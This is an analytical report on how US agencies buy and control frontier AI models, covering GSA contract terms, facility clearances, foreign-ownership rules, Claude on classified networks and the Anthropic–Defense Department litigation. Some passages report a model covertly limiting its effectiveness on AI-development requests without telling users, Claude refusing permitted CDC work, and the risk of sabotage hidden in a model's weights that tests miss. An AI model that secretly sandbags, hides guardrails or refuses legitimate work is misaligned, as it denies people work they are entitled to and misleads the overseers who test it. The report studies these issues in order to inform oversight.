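The neutrality terms are milder than before, but they still cover how a lab builds its model. A contractor must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to give accurate and objective answers, and agencies may test it for "unsolicited ideological content." GSA had to keep some neutrality terms because a July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow the unbiased AI principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the changes show how unworkable that requirement is.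 Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the wording still left "a little bit of room" for an official to pressure a vendor.

That pressure would work mostly through the right to suspend use. Under the June draft, suspension lasted until the supplier had dealt with its performance problems, which implied that the government needed such a problem to suspend a model. The government now "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." The practical difference may be small, since agencies could always stop using a product. But an official who suspended a model because of its politics would no longer have to cite a performance problem as the reason.

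Sellers complained more broadly that the clause departs from normal commercial terms. CGP (2026) argued in August that this worked against the administration's aim of getting agencies to adopt commercial AI. According to Alston & Bird, GSA officials had said at a July listening session that they wanted to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly. These aims conflict when a protection makes the government's version of a product differ from the commercial one. FedRAMP tried to avoid this problem when it stopped requiring approval for changes.

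### Replacing a model that agencies already use

The March draft requires a lab that sells a model directly to agencies to use reasonable efforts to give them any new major version, with its documentation, at least 30 days before retiring the old one, so that they can run both. For a minor version, the period is at least 15 days. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post about software contracts, reports that the clause in force has the same periods, so the June draft presumably had them too.

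The lab must also notify the government within seven days if it finds that the new version is materially more biased, less truthful or less capable, or has weaker guardrails. The seven days start when the lab identifies the problem, which could be weeks after the switch. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the lab evaluated it and any drawbacks. The same duty applies if the lab alters a model and keeps its name.

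The seven-day rule does not require a lab to report better performance, even if the new version is much better at breaking into computers, as long as its guardrails are no weaker. FedRAMP's change rules have the same gap, so an agency would have to learn of the new ability from the documentation or its own tests. If the lab adds the new model without retiring the old one, the evaluation window does not apply, and the agency gets only FedRAMP's notice, which can come two weeks after the model is added.

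The March draft might have required earlier warning in some cases. It called for 30 days' written notice before a planned material change to "the requirements" of another paragraph, which made contractors list the AI systems they used. Replacing a listed model could be read as such a change. But Crowell & Moring took the provision to be about privacy protections, so many sellers would probably not have thought it covered replacing a model.

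The March draft gave the agency no right to refuse the new version and keep the old one, and no published account of the later versions describes such a right. The agency can test the new model, suspend it or end the contract, but the old model still becomes unavailable on December 31. The March draft did let the two sides revise the terms on model changes in an individual order, so a large enough customer might have negotiated a longer overlap or even a veto.

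The window may not add much to what labs already do. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model on November 30 and recommended a newer one. That 61 days' notice was about twice what the clause requires. An agency probably gains more from the right to test the live system, because it can run the same tests on both versions and see what has become worse. But that right has weakened since March, when the draft required contractors to provide the tools for testing. They now need only make "best efforts" to do so.

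Agencies that buy a model through a company other than the lab that developed it get less protection. If the lab decides to retire the model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it, and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. The contractor cannot give agencies 30 days of overlap if the lab does not offer it. Many agencies first got frontier models through such contractors, so the exception could cover a lot of government use.

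### OneGov and the link to FedRAMP

OpenAI's discounted OneGov offer moved from a flat fee to charging by use in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). On October 27, GSA expanded its OneGov agreement with Anthropic to offer 40% off usage of Claude models, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

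A OneGov discount does not replace an authorization to operate, so few agencies could use a lab's discount if the lab had no FedRAMP-certified way to deliver its models.

The Schedule links the clause to FedRAMP more directly, because FedRAMP gave priority only to AI services sold through the Schedule. A lab that wanted faster certification had to sell on GSA's terms, which GSA can revise for all Schedule sellers at once. If those terms now include the clause, a lab that joined the Schedule partly to get through FedRAMP must accept duties on model changes, testing and neutrality that FedRAMP never imposed. A lab that rejected these duties could keep its certification but would lose its main route to civilian customers.

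It is less certain whether the clause already applies to the OneGov agreements. GSA expanded Anthropic's agreement eight days after the clause took effect, but contracting officers can choose whether to add new terms to an existing contract.

Pricing may matter more than the clause when an agency dislikes a new model. Under the old flat fee, an agency that stopped using ChatGPT had already paid for it. Under usage-based pricing with no minimum purchase, an agency can move its work to another lab's model without wasting money, provided it has authorized that model too.

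## Anthropic's facility clearance: rules for the company, its owners and its staff

A facility clearance applies to a company, whereas FedRAMP and GSA's contract clause deal mainly with its product. Anthropic holds a clearance at Top Secret, the highest of the three classification levels. DCSA, the agency that clears defense contractors, granted it after vetting the company for 18 months. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit over its later exclusion from government work. The judge ruled mostly for Anthropic, but an appeals court in Washington sided with the government in a parallel case, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

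When DCSA granted the clearance, Anthropic's terms for military users already banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The judge took this as a sign that the department did not consider the bans a security risk. The clearance is fairly weak evidence of that, because DCSA was deciding whether Anthropic could be trusted with secrets, and the clearance rules do not cover a supplier's usage policy.

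There is no public account of who sponsored Anthropic or what conditions DCSA set, partly because a company may not use its clearance in advertising. It may, however, advertise jobs that require a clearance.

### How a company gets a clearance

The rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which calls a facility clearance an "entity eligibility determination." A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, as eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out; the company cannot apply on its own. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified information, so a lab needs a sponsor that wants its help with classified work but does not strictly need to win a contract first.

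A company needs a clearance when it or its employees need access to classified information, so a lab does not necessarily need one for its model to run on a classified network. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and to deploy it on military systems, Anthropic hands the model to the department or a prime contractor. A lab that did only this might never see classified information. It would need a clearance once its engineers began helping with the classified work, for example by examining cases where the model fails.

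To qualify, a company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. It needs enough cleared employees to run its security program. Foreign influence must not be so strong that clearing the company would go against the national interest, and the company must not, in the government's judgment, pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests". That last condition is so broad that it could cover a lab's carelessness with model weights, or almost anything else that worried DCSA.

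The company must also fill three positions with US citizens who hold clearances as high as its own:

- The senior management official answers for the whole security system and cannot delegate that responsibility to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer runs security day to day.
- The insider threat program senior official looks for employees who might leak or steal.

One person can hold more than one of these positions. DCSA then looks at everyone else who could influence the company's management or its classified work, including majority shareholders. It can require them to get clearances or let the board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person will not have access to classified information and cannot adversely affect how the company performs classified contracts. A board would find it hard to affirm this about a chief executive who actually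 runs the company.

This could give the government strong leverage over a lab's leadership. If it revoked the senior management official's clearance, the company would have to replace that official or lose its own clearance, and the courts would probably offer little help. Officials are not known to have used this power against a frontier lab. It would be a drastic step, and a lab with little classified business might give up its clearance instead.

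A lab can limit how much of the company the rules cover by the way it organizes its classified work. If it does the work in a branch office, its headquarters must hold a clearance at least as high as the branch's. If it sets up a subsidiary, DCSA considers the parent and the subsidiary separately, and may decide that the parent does not need a clearance.

### Duties after the clearance

A company with a facility clearance needs separate DCSA approval of its storage and handling arrangements before it can keep classified material on its premises. It must also run an insider-threat program, which gathers and reports signs that someone might misuse classified access. In practice, this means combining security, cybersecurity and personnel records that might otherwise be kept in different departments. Cleared employees take insider-threat training every year.

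The reporting duties cover events that most technology companies would consider private. A cleared company must tell DCSA about changes in its ownership or senior managers, suspicious approaches to cleared employees, and "adverse information" about those employees, though not rumors. It must immediately investigate any loss of classified information and, if the loss is confirmed, eventually name the people mainly responsible. Cleared employees must report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. Anthropic has advertised for a specialist to handle these reports and clearance applications, and to stand in for its facility security officer.

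Some of the duties apply beyond classified work. A cleared company must report actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage "at any of its locations" to the FBI. A lab that suspected a foreign agent of stealing weights from its ordinary research office would apparently have to report this even though the weights were not classified. The rules on cyber incidents are narrower. A defense contractor must immediately report an incident on an approved classified system, but for its unclassified systems it follows whatever its contracts require. The department can ask for access to equipment to find out whether an intruder took the department's information, but not to investigate the theft of weights in general.

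DCSA reviews every cleared company periodically, sometimes without notice. According to eCFR, it may examine employees and "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor." Read literally, this would include a lab's training clusters, though the purpose of the review is to check that the company protects classified information and follows the clearance rules. An inspector who found poorly protected weights on an unclassified cluster would struggle to identify a rule the lab had broken. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year between government reviews, and its senior management official must certify in writing that the company has fixed any problems.

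If DCSA invalidates a clearance, the company cannot win new classified contracts but can continue existing ones if the customer agrees. If DCSA revokes it, the company must return or dispose of the classified material it holds. A lab that loses its classified customers can also lose its clearance, even if it has done nothing wrong, because it no longer needs access to classified information. It would then need a new sponsor to regain it.

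### Foreign owners

Any company seeking a facility clearance must disclose its foreign investors, lenders, directors and income on Standard Form 328. It must also state whether any foreign person owns 5% or more of any class of its shares. A "yes" leads DCSA to consider whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), but does not by itself disqualify the company.

A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. A foreign government that could use such power in the future also counts, even if it has never done so. The power can come from shares, a contract or influence over who joins the board. No percentage of foreign ownership automatically makes a company fail the test. DCSA also weighs the foreign country's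 record of espionage against the United States, the company's record of obeying US law and the sensitivity of the information the company would see.

Foreign influence can come from sources other than ownership. If a company depends on a foreign lender or customer, for example, DCSA can ask it to change the loan or find other income. The rules describe several remedies for foreign shareholders, listed here from mildest to most severe.

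| Remedy | Typical situation | What the foreign owner gives up | Company's access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has no right to a board seat | Any claim to classified information, which the board certifies each year | Not restricted |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Influence over classified work; at least one cleared US outsider joins the board | Not restricted |
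| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | A board majority, but not its minority seats or its voice in the business | Top Secret and some other categories usually require a separate finding that access is consistent with national security |
| Proxy agreement | The owner would otherwise control the company | Its votes, which government-approved US citizens cast | Not restricted |
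| Voting trust | The owner would otherwise control the company | Its votes and legal title to its shares | Not restricted |

The remedies that restrict the owner most leave the company freest to do classified work. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a say in the business, but the company must meet an extra requirement to access the most sensitive information. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner keeps little beyond the financial benefits, though it can retain a veto over a few large decisions, such as selling the company's main assets, merging or filing for bankruptcy. The people who vote the owner's shares must be cleared US citizens living in the United States, with no previous ties to the owner or the company.

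All these remedies except a board resolution also require a permanent security committee of the board, normally made up of the board's approved outsiders and cleared executives. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. The company needs a plan to keep non-citizen employees away from information they are not allowed to see, with measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas. DCSA may also require a plan for separating the company's networks from the owner's.

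These are the most intrusive powers over a company's governance in the clearance system. The government can take away a shareholder's votes without buying any shares, but only if the shareholder is foreign and the company wants to get or keep a clearance. The rules also let the government impose "any security method, safeguard, or restriction" that it believes necessary to protect classified information and the performance of classified contracts from foreign influence. DCSA could perhaps use this to demand better protection for weights that a lab supplies for classified work, by arguing that a foreign investor might tamper with them. There is no public example of this.

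Foreign state money is common in frontier labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, took part in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, it listed the Qatar Investment Authority and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, among its investors. A subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala had bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX in 2024. CNBC reported at the time that the shares carried no voting rights and that the sellers had ruled out Saudi buyers over national security concerns.

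The labs have not announced any FOCI remedies, and DCSA does not normally publish its agreements. Anthropic's clearance is at Top Secret, so a special security agreement would usually have required an additional national-security finding. None of its foreign state investors is publicly known to have a board seat, so DCSA may have required only a board resolution or nothing at all. Even a small investor could matter more if it had a contractual veto over important decisions, but such terms are usually private.

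A cleared lab must also tell DCSA when it begins merger or takeover talks with a foreign buyer, identify the buyer and propose a way to limit the buyer's influence. DCSA's review runs alongside any by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that examines foreign investments for security risks. But the government's leverage depends on how much the lab values classified work. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, much less than the company raised from investors that September. If officials made a lab choose between classified work and investment, it could well choose investment.

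FOCI reviews may soon cover labs that do no classified work. On May 7, 2026, the Department of Defense proposed to make many contractors doing unclassified work disclose their ownership to DCSA and, where necessary, accept FOCI remedies, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). The department had already adopted the policy in an internal instruction (Department of Defense, 2024). The rule could even apply to commercial-type contracts if a designated senior official found a potential risk to national security, according to Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026). This could matter a great deal for frontier labs, because most of what they sell to the government is versions of their commercial products. The comment period closed on July 6, according to the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks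 Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026).

### Who can hold a personnel clearance

Only US citizens, including naturalized citizens, can get a personnel clearance. The company must first decide that the employee needs access to classified information for a contract. If the government approves the clearance, the employee signs a nondisclosure agreement and can then see only the classified information needed for the job. An employee who loses the clearance loses that access immediately, but the company does not have to fire them, and they can continue doing unclassified research.

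A non-citizen can sometimes get a limited access authorization instead. This is meant for rare cases in which a specific contract urgently needs someone's unusual skills and no suitable US citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request. The authorization cannot cover Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the government has not cleared for release to the person's own country, so a French or Chinese researcher at Anthropic could not use it to work on a Top Secret intelligence project.

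This could exclude a large share of the people who build frontier models. The labs do not generally publish their employees' citizenship, but MacroPolo, a former think tank at the Paulson Institute, used papers accepted at a major conference in 2022 to estimate where leading AI researchers came from. Of the researchers in the top fifth who worked at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures are a poor guide to how many lab employees are foreign citizens, because many of the researchers have become Americans and some work at universities. Still, a lab that restricted its main research to people who could get clearances would probably lose many of its best researchers.

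The Pentagon raised this problem in its dispute with Anthropic, arguing that the company's foreign employees were a security risk. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public sector business, replied in a sworn declaration that its personnel go through US clearance vetting. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared staff had developed models for classified use, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. His reply addresses the concern well for the people who adapt Claude for classified customers, but less well for foreign nationals who work on the underlying models, because non-citizens cannot hold clearances.

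A lab may request only as many clearances as it needs for its contracts and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees," so proposals to clear whole labs would require a change in the rules. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with industry and government experts, lists vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities, rather than classified documents, as one of its priorities.

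### An example: 60 cleared staff in a lab of 3,000

Suppose a lab has a Top Secret contract, and a foreign state's investment fund owns 6% of its shares but has no board seat or special veto. The lab would have to disclose the fund on Standard Form 328, and DCSA might accept a board resolution as a sufficient safeguard. If the fund later obtained a board seat, the lab would have to report the change, and DCSA would probably want a security control agreement.

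Besides the 60, the lab needs clearances for its three security officials and for any directors or executives whom DCSA does not allow the board to exclude. If there are seven such directors and executives, 70 people need clearances in total.

| | Within the rules' reach | Mostly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| People | The 70 who need clearances | Everyone else, including non-citizens who train the lab's commercial models |
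| Buildings | Headquarters, and any office where classified work happens | Training clusters that hold no classified information |
| Decisions | Who runs security; how the lab disciplines staff for security violations; deals that increase foreign influence | What to train; when to release it; whom to hire for uncleared jobs; the usage policy |

If the lab trains a model on classified documents, officials would probably treat the resulting weights as classified, because the model might reproduce the documents' contents. The lab would then need an approved system to hold the weights, and only cleared people could work with them. A lab that supplies its ordinary model and lets the customer handle the classified documents avoids most of these requirements.

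The biggest gap is in the supply of ordinary models. One of the lab's 2,930 uncleared employees might be able to alter a commercial model that later runs on a Top Secret network. The clearance rules do not require the lab to vet that person, even if a cleared colleague delivers the model. The customer can test the model before using it, but a good saboteur would try to make changes that the tests miss. Cleared defense suppliers also use uncleared staff and unclassified components, so this is not unique to AI. But a few people at a lab can change how the whole product behaves, and it is usually harder to inspect a model's weights than a piece of hardware. (Export controls can reach foreign employees whom the clearance rules leave alone.)

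### Microsoft's engineers in China

The government has had trouble enforcing its staffing rules even against one of its largest suppliers. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The engineers could not work on the systems directly, so they passed instructions to "digital escorts," US citizens with security clearances, who entered the commands for them. The escorts often knew much less about the software than the engineers, and one told ProPublica that escorts had no real way to tell whether a command was malicious.

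The systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, below the classified levels, so the rules for classified contracts were not the main safeguard. DISA was supposed to consider who managed the supplier's infrastructure, and Microsoft said it had told the government about its use of escorts. But when ProPublica asked DISA about the practice, a spokesman struggled to find anyone who knew of it. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department in 2025. In it, Microsoft described escorted access for workers who had not passed the usual screening, but did not mention that some of them were in China.

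Within days of the first public report of the practice, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud services, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. In August, Hegseth announced that the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and was requiring the company to pay for an outside audit. The department also began its own investigation of whether the engineers had planted anything in its systems. In September, it changed its requirements to bar cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems.

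So officials could force a very large company to change who worked on an approved service without revoking anything. But they acted only after journalists reported the arrangement, roughly a decade after it began. The approval process had relied on Microsoft to describe its own workforce, and reviewers had either missed the significance of the escorts or accepted it. A frontier lab with uncleared researchers abroad could pass the same kind of review if its paperwork described their access in similarly general terms. Microsoft remained a major supplier to the department, which would have found it very hard to move its systems elsewhere.

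## Claude on classified networks: who can change or stop the model

Once Anthropic hands over a Claude model for officials to use on classified networks, the company cannot read what users type, change how the model behaves or switch it off. Microsoft's engineers in China could affect Defense Department systems because Microsoft ran those systems from day to day, a role Anthropic does not have on these networks.

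Most of the public evidence about who can change or stop Claude on classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuits over its exclusion from Defense Department work. Ramasamy, Anthropic's public sector head, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, described the arrangement under oath. Both had an interest in showing that Anthropic has little control. But the department, which runs the networks with its contractors, was well placed to contradict them and offered no evidence that they were wrong. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore treated their account as undisputed.

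### From first use to Claude Gov

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic, which Amodei runs, as the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks. Intelligence agencies also had OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network in 2024, but Microsoft had deployed it. By early 2026, according to Amodei, agencies were using Claude for purposes including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

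According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a blog post that summarizes some of the company's evidence, Anthropic employees with security clearances fine-tuned a Claude Sonnet model for the classified environment. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples.) Anthropic later developed a version for national security users on its own initiative and at its own expense. Since March 2025, the Defense Department has used a family of such models, called Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

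In June 2025, GSA and the Defense Department authorized Claude at FedRAMP High and at IL4 and IL5. This authorization did not cover classified networks, which needed other approvals whose details are not public. In August, Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts as well.

Claude Gov has weaker protections against misuse than the commercial product. Anthropic's commercial safeguards look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything or affect the model's answers. Anthropic's usage policy for the department's platform partners was also looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned lethal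 autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Isolation affects training less than any other protection. Anthropic trains its models to follow certain values and refuse certain requests, and the results are stored in the weights, so a copy on an isolated network keeps them.

### How a new version replaces an old one

Anthropic cannot patch Claude as a software company patches an ordinary program. To change the model, it has to train a new one that replaces the old one completely. On Defense Department systems, the replacement goes roughly as follows:

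1. Anthropic supplies the new model to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. The cloud provider and the department test the model's security and evaluate its behavior. They give it prompts that resemble the work it would do, then compare its answers with baseline results from models and with answers from people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. It only responds to the department's feedback and requests.
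3. The department decides whether to approve the model for operational use, and when to deploy it.
4. The new model takes the place of the old one.

This gives officials much more control over versions than they have over a commercial cloud service. OpenAI could give agencies GPT-5.6 before notifying them, but here the model does not change until the department agrees. The department can also, at least technically, keep an old version running, because Anthropic cannot retire it remotely. Agencies that use OpenAI's own government service cannot do this.

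The department's control comes mostly from the network's isolation, not from any rule about AI. An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to the supplier's systems, so somebody with access has to install any new model. The department can therefore refuse a new model, as it could refuse an update to any other software.

The department can veto a model and explain what it disliked, but Anthropic decides whether to train another one and what to change. The department does not seem to have pressed very hard for changes. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live blog of a July 2026 hearing, reports that government lawyer James Harlow told the judge the department had never asked Anthropic for a special model. It wanted the existing product without Anthropic's limits on its use.

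It is hard to judge how demanding the tests are, because there is no public account of how long they take, what score a model needs, or whether the department has ever rejected a version of Claude.

### What Anthropic can do after installation

Anthropic can do very little to change or stop Claude on a classified network. AIChief reported that Ramasamy, in a March 2026 declaration, described Claude as running on an air-gapped system that a contractor manages, with no way for Anthropic to push an update remotely. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic took the same position in the appeals court in April.

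Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts either, so it cannot tell whether anyone is breaking the usage policy. The policy is a contractual promise with no technical enforcement. At best, a breach would show up in the monitor's risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. It is not public who does. Presumably the department or the contractor that runs the system can, but the monitor takes no action itself, so someone would have to look at the scores and decide to act.

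The department can stop using Claude whenever it likes, but removing it has been slow. In early March 2026, its chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In late July, Harlow expected the department to finish by September 30. Several civilian agencies had cut off access within days of the president's order in February. The department probably needed longer because defense contractors had built Claude into other products and some of its staff relied on Claude for work they could not simply drop.

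### Back doors, drift and disabling

The department's formal case against Claude began with a four-page memo dated March 2, 2026, by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He made several claims about what Anthropic could do to a model the military was using, most of which did not hold up in the litigation.

| Michael's claim | Evidence in the California case | What became of it |
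|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model | The government stopped relying on it |
| Claude could contain back doors | The memo named no technical means of access | The department audited its existing Anthropic technology for intrusions and did not claim to have found anything malicious |
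| Claude could "drift," getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model does not change | The government turned to the risk in new versions |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or unapproved changes | The department tests every version before use | This became the government's main argument, under the name "model poisoning" |

The government quickly backed away from the claim that Anthropic might disable Claude. On March 17, Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern."

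Michael's memo would have been fairly accurate if the military had used Claude through Anthropic's own commercial service, where Anthropic could read some of the prompts, replace the model and cut off the account. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the department had misunderstood how the technology worked on the department's own systems. She thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if asked.

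Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. This worry was more reasonable, since a commander might not have time to call. But it was about what the contract allowed, and Claude would have kept working if the commander had gone ahead without calling.

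### What stays in the weights

Isolation prevents Anthropic from interfering with a model after delivery, but it doesn't change what Anthropic trained into the model beforehand. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) cites two examples. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains Claude to follow a written constitution. Kaplan described the constitution as a set of principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

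Testers can fairly easily detect a narrow refusal, such as Claude declining to help plan a certain kind of strike, by asking for that help. A general disposition is harder to test for. A model that places some value on privacy might complete a thousand routine intelligence tasks and then hold back on an unusual one that no tester thought of. Testers cannot rule this out by reading the model's weights, because nobody can yet determine everything a model will and won't do from those billions of numbers.

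Deliberate sabotage would be even harder to detect, because a supplier could train a model to misbehave only in circumstances that a test is unlikely to cover. Harlow contrasted Claude with a rifle, which the department can take apart to check against its specifications. He said each new version of a model gives the supplier another chance to add a guardrail that the department does not know about. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, proposed setting aside the question of a kill switch. "The model is unpredictable," he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

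This is a real problem but a weak reason to single out Anthropic. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model, so buying from another lab would not remove the problem. The government also had no evidence that Anthropic had ever tampered with a model or planned to, and it did not explain why the department's tests would miss the changes it feared.

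The department could in principle protect itself by refusing new versions and keeping one that it has already tested and used for months. The appeals court did not think this was realistic. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, the majority wrote that the department cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber." Models improve so quickly that one from two years ago would be a serious handicap. So Anthropic's real leverage is over the next model, which it can train as it likes or decline to supply. (The California court gave more weight to the department's control over which versions it deploys, and the appeals court to Anthropic's control over training. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, 2026, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.)

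Anthropic's handling of its commercial models makes the worry about undisclosed guardrails easier to take seriously. In June 2026, the system card for its new Fable and Mythos models, a document about their testing and limits, revealed that the models would recognize requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguards visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

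There is no sign that this policy affected Claude Gov, and it came three months after Michael's memo, so it cannot have been a reason for the exclusion. Anthropic had disclosed it, though not very prominently. But the episode shows a gap in testing a model by prompting it. Testers can easily spot a refusal, but they may mistake a deliberately mediocre answer for the best the model can do. Such a limit would still apply on a classified network if the lab had trained it into the model's weights, but not if it were a separate filter on the lab's servers.

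### The refusals at the CDC

The government's preferred example of a guardrail interfering with work came from a civilian agency. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Harlow told Judge Lin that a guardrail had stopped the agency from doing something it was permitted to do. The department feared the same thing could happen when the lives of troops or civilians were at stake.

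Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using the general commercial model, not Claude Gov. The prompts are not public, but the CDC studies dangerous pathogens, and a commercial model that won't help strangers make biological weapons may well refuse questions that are routine for a government epidemiologist. Refusing some legitimate experts may be acceptable when the customers are the general public, but it makes much less sense for an agency whose staff the government has already vetted.

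So an official who approves "Claude" may be approving a model that won't do the agency's work. Two models with the same name can refuse quite different requests, and a FedRAMP assessment would not reveal this. The CDC could have found the problem beforehand by running its own typical prompts through the model, much as the Defense Department does before it approves a version.

Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the solution. The fix seems to have taken some time, since Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved" in an email it sent to the department during the contract negotiations, in December 2025 or later.

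The case supports the government only in showing that Anthropic's restrictions stopped an agency from doing legitimate work and that the agency needed Anthropic's help to get around them. But the restrictions were on a product for the general public, and Anthropic loosened them when it learned of the problem. The case is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly put new restrictions into a model built for national security users.

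### What isolation costs

If the same refusals occurred on a classified network, they would probably take longer to fix. Anthropic cannot see failed prompts there, and users might not be allowed to describe them to anyone without a clearance. Anthropic's cleared staff could help, for example by suggesting how to reword the request. If that did not work, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the department would have to test, approve and install it.

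The same goes for flaws that Anthropic discovers elsewhere. Suppose commercial users find a prompt that reliably makes Claude ignore its instructions. Anthropic could add a filter for that prompt to its own service while it worked on a better solution. On a classified network, it could only warn the department, which would have to restrict Claude's use or accept the flaw until a new version arrived.

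Isolation also makes it hard for the supplier to know how well its model works. Ramasamy testified that Anthropic had received only positive feedback on Claude's performance from its government customers. That is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts, so it learns of a failure only if a customer notices and reports it.

Misuse is the more serious blind spot. On its commercial service, Anthropic can look for signs that someone is using Claude for mass surveillance. On a classified network the people best placed to notice are the department and its contractors, who may also be the ones doing it. There are good reasons for keeping a supplier away from military secrets, and inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate in its place. But they would need to know what to look for, and the model's developer usually understands its weaknesses better than they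 do. (OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the department reportedly includes a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater.")

Anthropic cannot see how Claude is used on classified networks, so it has to ask. According to media reports that Anthropic filed in court, the company raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to how the military had used Claude. Michael still cited the inquiry as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working.

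## GenAI.mil: how ChatGPT and Grok were approved for Impact Level 5

For unclassified work, the Defense Department offers AI tools through GenAI.mil, a portal for its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal opened on December 9, 2025 with one tool, a government version of Google's Gemini. By early February the department had also announced Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, but staff could not use either until August 31, 2026. (Claude was supposed to join them, until the department fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use it.)

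All three tools are approved at IL5, so staff can use them with sensitive but unclassified information. Individual services can set stricter rules. Navy guidance, for example, allows controlled unclassified information on the portal but not personally identifiable or health information, according to Military Times (2026).

In his message launching GenAI.mil, Hegseth told staff to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). A January memo made the portal the Navy's mandatory platform for generative AI at IL5 and gave Navy and Marine Corps commands until April 30 to move to it. Gemini was still the only model on the portal on that date. The slow approvals left Google without a competitor there for almost nine months.

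### How long the labs waited

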